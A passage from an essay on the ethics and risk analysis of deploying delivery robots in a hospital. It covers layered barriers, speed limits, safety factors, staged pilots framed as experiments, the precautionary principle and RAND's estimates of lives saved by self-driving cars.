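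Barriers can also protect against unknown causes of failure. Sweden's planned nuclear waste store would surround a copper canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. Hansson says the usual standards of probabilistic analysis would not require all these layers, but the clay may hold if the copper fails for a reason nobody considered.

Combining barriers works only if they do not fail together. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. If a shared cause, such as a faulty update, also disables all three one time in 50, they all fail about one time in 48. The release lever is a good barrier partly because it is mechanical, so no update can disable it.

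### Halving the robot's speed

Slowing the robot down is a form of inherently safe design. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. For the 120 kg robot:

At 1.5 m/s: ½ × 120 × 1.5² = 135 joules

At 0.75 m/s: ½ × 120 × 0.75² = 33.75 joules

Halving the robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, whether a collision is caused by a dead scanner, a flaw in the learned vision or a child running out from behind a trolley. It also shortens the stopping distance, which would prevent some collisions. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.75 m/s reduces that distance from 1.05 metres to about 0.34.

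The slower robot can still hurt people. Halving its speed only halves its momentum, which may matter more than kinetic energy when it nudges a frail patient off balance, and its motors could still pin somebody against a wall. It also takes twice as long to clear a fire doorway. Hansson notes that drivers whose cars have better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Hospital staff might similarly cut in front of a slow robot more often.

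A low speed does not protect anyone from a robot's bad decisions either. In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle give the example of a robot that brings a patient a box of medicine without being sure it is the right one. They propose that the robot assess such risks while it works and treat a drug delivery as high risk until it is confident that it has the correct box. The robot could still be confident and wrong, so the hospital should also have a nurse scan the box.

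A speed limit on the robot softens even collisions that nobody foresaw. Voos and Ertle argue that measures taken during design require people to foresee the hazards, but this is true only of some measures, such as a sensor for detecting stairs.

Slower robots make fewer deliveries. Suppose halving their speed cuts the hospital's benefit from $5 to $3 per robot-hour and halves the rate of serious injuries.

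| Injury rate at full speed | Yearly result at full speed | Yearly result at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | +$700,000 | +$450,000 |
| 10 per million hours | −$2,000,000 | −$900,000 |

With the limit, the hospital gives up $250,000 a year if the robots are good and avoids $1,100,000 in losses if they are bad, though a bad fleet would still not be worth running. Varying the limit by corridor and time of day would keep more of the benefit without relying on the robot to recognise people.

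### How much margin is enough

A critic could ask why the hospital should only halve the robot's speed rather than reduce it further. At a tenth of the speed, the robot would have only 1.35 joules of kinetic energy, but it would be nearly useless. Without probabilities, nobody seems able to say which speed between these two gives a large enough margin.

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, accept that such rules can go beyond the evidence. In their invented example from toxicology, a study finds no harm in rats at 4 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. Assessors divide this by 10 and call anything below 0.4 mg safe for humans. But a statistical analysis of the same information can show only that the highest harmless dose lies between about 0.15 and 33 mg, so 0.4 mg might be too much.

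Clausen and Cantwell defend simple numerical safety rules by pointing out that one number can reflect a lot of experience. Drivers who stay three seconds behind the car in front allow for reaction time and brake performance without calculating either. In some fields, people have adjusted safety factors over many years in response to failures and new research, and the factors may still be sound even where nobody remembers all the reasons for them. Clausen and Cantwell add that people often need an answer before better data exist, and that any verdict of "sufficiently safe" is provisional.

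This is a good defence of the safety factor for a robot's frame or brake, because engineers have long experience of similar parts. It is weaker for learned vision, where any safety factor has had less time to develop. There the hospital has to weigh the drawbacks of each precaution. It can keep adding precautions while they are as cheap as a $400 lever, and stop when they start to delay medicines that patients need. That is a rough judgement, but the hospital could not calculate the best speed either if it knew only that the injury rate was between 1 and 10 per million hours.

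### Deployment as an experiment

The hospital can learn more about the margins it needs by starting small. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A robot that learns from its whole fleet is probably experimental, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design.

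Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Better forecasting helps, but some surprises will remain, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually and improving it as its effects appear.

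Schiaffonati calls field tests of robots explorative experiments. They test whether a machine does its job in a real setting. Researchers gain control only as they discover which conditions matter, instead of fixing the conditions in advance as they would to test a theory in a controlled laboratory experiment. For example, designers may be almost unable to predict how a robot will avoid a round obstacle they did not model, because the robot can make errors in sensing, deciding and moving.

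She also observes that the designers often run these experiments themselves, so they are not independent of the result. The hospital's own staff should therefore decide what counts as a failure.

Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment of this kind, drawing on medical codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki. The conditions rest on four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. Schiaffonati applies the conditions to rescue robots, and the hospital could adapt many of her suggestions.

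| Condition | Rescue robot | Hospital pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up gradually | Start in small buildings without victims | Start with five robots moving linen at night |
| Monitor risks and protect privacy | An operator watches the robot constantly | Staff log near misses, and the robots delete images promptly |
| Be able and willing to stop | A large red button | Any nurse can stop a robot, and the hospital can pause the fleet without asking the supplier |
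| Contain the risks | Soft outer materials | Half speed and soft bumpers |
| Avoid dependence on one technology | Switch to flying robots if wheels work badly | Keep the old carts and lease the robots for a year at a time |
| Inform people | Lights and sounds that reveal the robot | Notices and a briefing on each ward |
| Let people withdraw | A conscious victim can refuse to let the robot carry her | A patient can have a porter bring her medicine |
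| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Payment, as with insurance | $1,500,000 for a serious injury, without proof of fault |

Another condition is that the experiment should not undermine people's ability to cope with surprises. If the hospital cut ten jobs and an update then disabled the robots, it might have too few porters to carry blood samples.

Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than every individual's consent, because nobody can identify everyone whom a technology may affect, and a single refusal would block it, however large the benefits. He adds protection for vulnerable people so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice them. A hospital board may not be democratically legitimate, so it should at least seek approval from a council that patients elect. Patients also cannot fully withdraw, since one who has a porter bring her medicine still meets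 the robots in the corridor. This makes it more important to keep the robots away from the frailest patients.

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. The experiment needs only a reasonable prospect of social benefit, which almost any supplier could promise, because nobody yet knows enough to compare benefits with risks. Van de Poel also gives no weights for cases where conditions conflict. He intends the conditions as a framework for argument and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override them. A board determined to buy the robots could therefore set a condition aside, but it would have to state its reason.

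According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, supporters and opponents of a new technology both assume that the decision to introduce it is made only once. In a staged pilot, they can instead debate which results would justify expanding or stopping the pilot, and that question may be easier to settle.

### What five robots can teach in a year

A pilot of five robots would run for 20,000 hours in a year. If nobody suffers a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is

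3 ÷ 20,000 = 150 per million hours

This is 45 times the break-even rate, and the pilot would have to continue for 45 years without a serious injury to lower the bound to that rate.

One year without a serious injury is also weak evidence that the robots are safe. Robots that cause 10 serious injuries per million hours have an 82% chance of such a year, compared with 98% for robots that cause 1. If the board initially thought these two rates equally likely, a year without a serious injury would raise its confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only about 54%.

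The pilot is much better at revealing common hazards that nobody listed.

| How often the hazard occurs | Chance that five robots reveal it in a year | Chance that 50 robots reveal it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 robot-hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 10,000 | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100,000 | 18% | 86% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 2% | 18% |

Staff have to record a robot's safety incidents even when nobody gets hurt. Koopman counts it as a safety incident when a self-driving car blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus, whether or not anyone is injured. A hospital that logged only injuries would have no record of a robot that blocked a resuscitation team for ten seconds without harming the patient.

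The hospital can also stage rare events instead of waiting for them. It could leave a switched-off robot in a fire doorway during a drill and time how long staff take to move it, then repeat the test at night, when fewer staff are on duty.

Counting near misses could help the hospital estimate the injury rate. At the ratio assumed earlier, 100 near misses for every serious injury, the pilot would average 2 near misses a year at the lower injury rate and 20 at the higher one, which the hospital could easily tell apart. But if the more dangerous robots had only 10 near misses per serious injury, they would also average 2 a year, so the pilot would look reassuring even though they caused serious injuries ten times as often.

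Some problems appear only in larger fleets. Five robots form 10 pairs that could block each other at a lift, while 50 form 1,225. The hospital should therefore add robots in stages and keep monitoring after each stage.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a name for several rules about acting before the evidence is complete. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible harm. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration adopted a version of this for the environment. In its strong form, nobody may introduce a technology that could cause serious harm until its supporters have shown it is safe.

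Under the weak form, the hospital should fit the release levers even though nobody knows how often a robot will lose power in a doorway. Few people would object to this rule, but it does not settle whether to deploy the robots. The hospital also needs some idea of how much a precaution helps before calling it cost-effective.

The strong form settles the question, but mostly by ruling robots out. If "safe" means an injury rate below break-even, the supplier would need 900,000 hours of operation without an injury to show that a robot is safe, and only deployed robots could accumulate those hours. Schiaffonati objects that precaution can stop any technology whose effects are uncertain. Van de Poel thinks both precautionary and strictly evidence-based approaches can blind people to surprises. He also warns that dramatic scenarios, such as tiny robots that multiply until they consume the planet,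 distract from more important problems.

Requiring proof of safety only in some cases is easier to defend. The supplier should have to demonstrate safety where testing is easy, as it is for moving a robot that has stopped working, or where harm could spread widely before anyone could stop it, as with a faulty update.

### The cost of waiting

People can die while others wait for proof, as RAND argued about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. Users of the model that Kalra and Groves built for this work must make assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how much extra travel self-driving cars will encourage, and how far owners can upgrade them.

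RAND's estimate that self-driving cars would save 1.1 million lives if introduced early and 580,000 if introduced late depends on several assumptions. RAND assumed that cars introduced in 2020 would improve from 10% to about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and would cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. It also assumed that nearly perfect cars introduced in 2040 would reach that share in 30 years.

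A much simpler model shows how far the result depends on improvement. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Self-driving cars cover 10% of miles in their first decade on sale and 40% in their second, and any improvement takes effect at the start of the second decade. The lives saved each year are then

40,000 × share of miles × reduction in the death rate

| Policy and assumption | Lives saved in years 1–10 | Lives saved in years 11–20 |
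|---|---|---|
| Start now at 10% safer, improve to 90% | 4,000 | 144,000 |
| Start now at 10% safer, never improve | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Wait ten years, start at 90% safer | 0 | 36,000 |
| Start now at 10% more dangerous, improve to 90% safer | −4,000 | 144,000 |
| Start now at 10% more dangerous, never improve | −4,000 | −16,000 |

Nearly all the advantage of starting early comes in the second decade, when the cars are common and much safer. Similarly, Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that RAND's early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the simple model, waiting saves more lives if cars already on sale stop improving while cars in testing continue to improve.

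The fourth row illustrates a bolder proposal. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save more lives, if developers use the early experience to improve them quickly. In the fifth row, the cars do not improve, so allowing them early causes additional deaths without saving lives later.

Kalra and Groves found that waiting led, at best, to a comparable number of deaths in the long term. This result required cars to improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that judgement. Waymo reports that its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, after only 271 million miles, which is less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. But Waymo needed public roads to gain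 that experience, so its record supports gradual deployment more than waiting for perfection in private.

The hospital lacks RAND's main assurance, that the robots are safer than the alternative from the start. Suppose the board thinks injury rates of 1 and 10 per million hours are equally likely, and expects to know which is correct after one year. Over five years, it would keep or expand the fleet if the rate is 1 and withdraw it if the rate is 10.

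| First year | Five-year result if the robots are good | Five-year result if they are bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 robots | +$3,500,000 | −$2,000,000 | +$750,000 |
| Five robots | +$2,870,000 | −$200,000 | +$1,335,000 |
| No robots, ever | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The pilot's delay loses the hospital $630,000 of benefit if the robots are good, but the pilot avoids $1,800,000 of harm if they are bad. Starting with all 50 would be better on average only if the board were more than about 74% confident that the robots were good. These figures assume that the hospital can learn the injury rate from near misses. If its only evidence is a year without serious injuries, its confidence will rise from 50% to just 54%, and it will face almost the same choice again.
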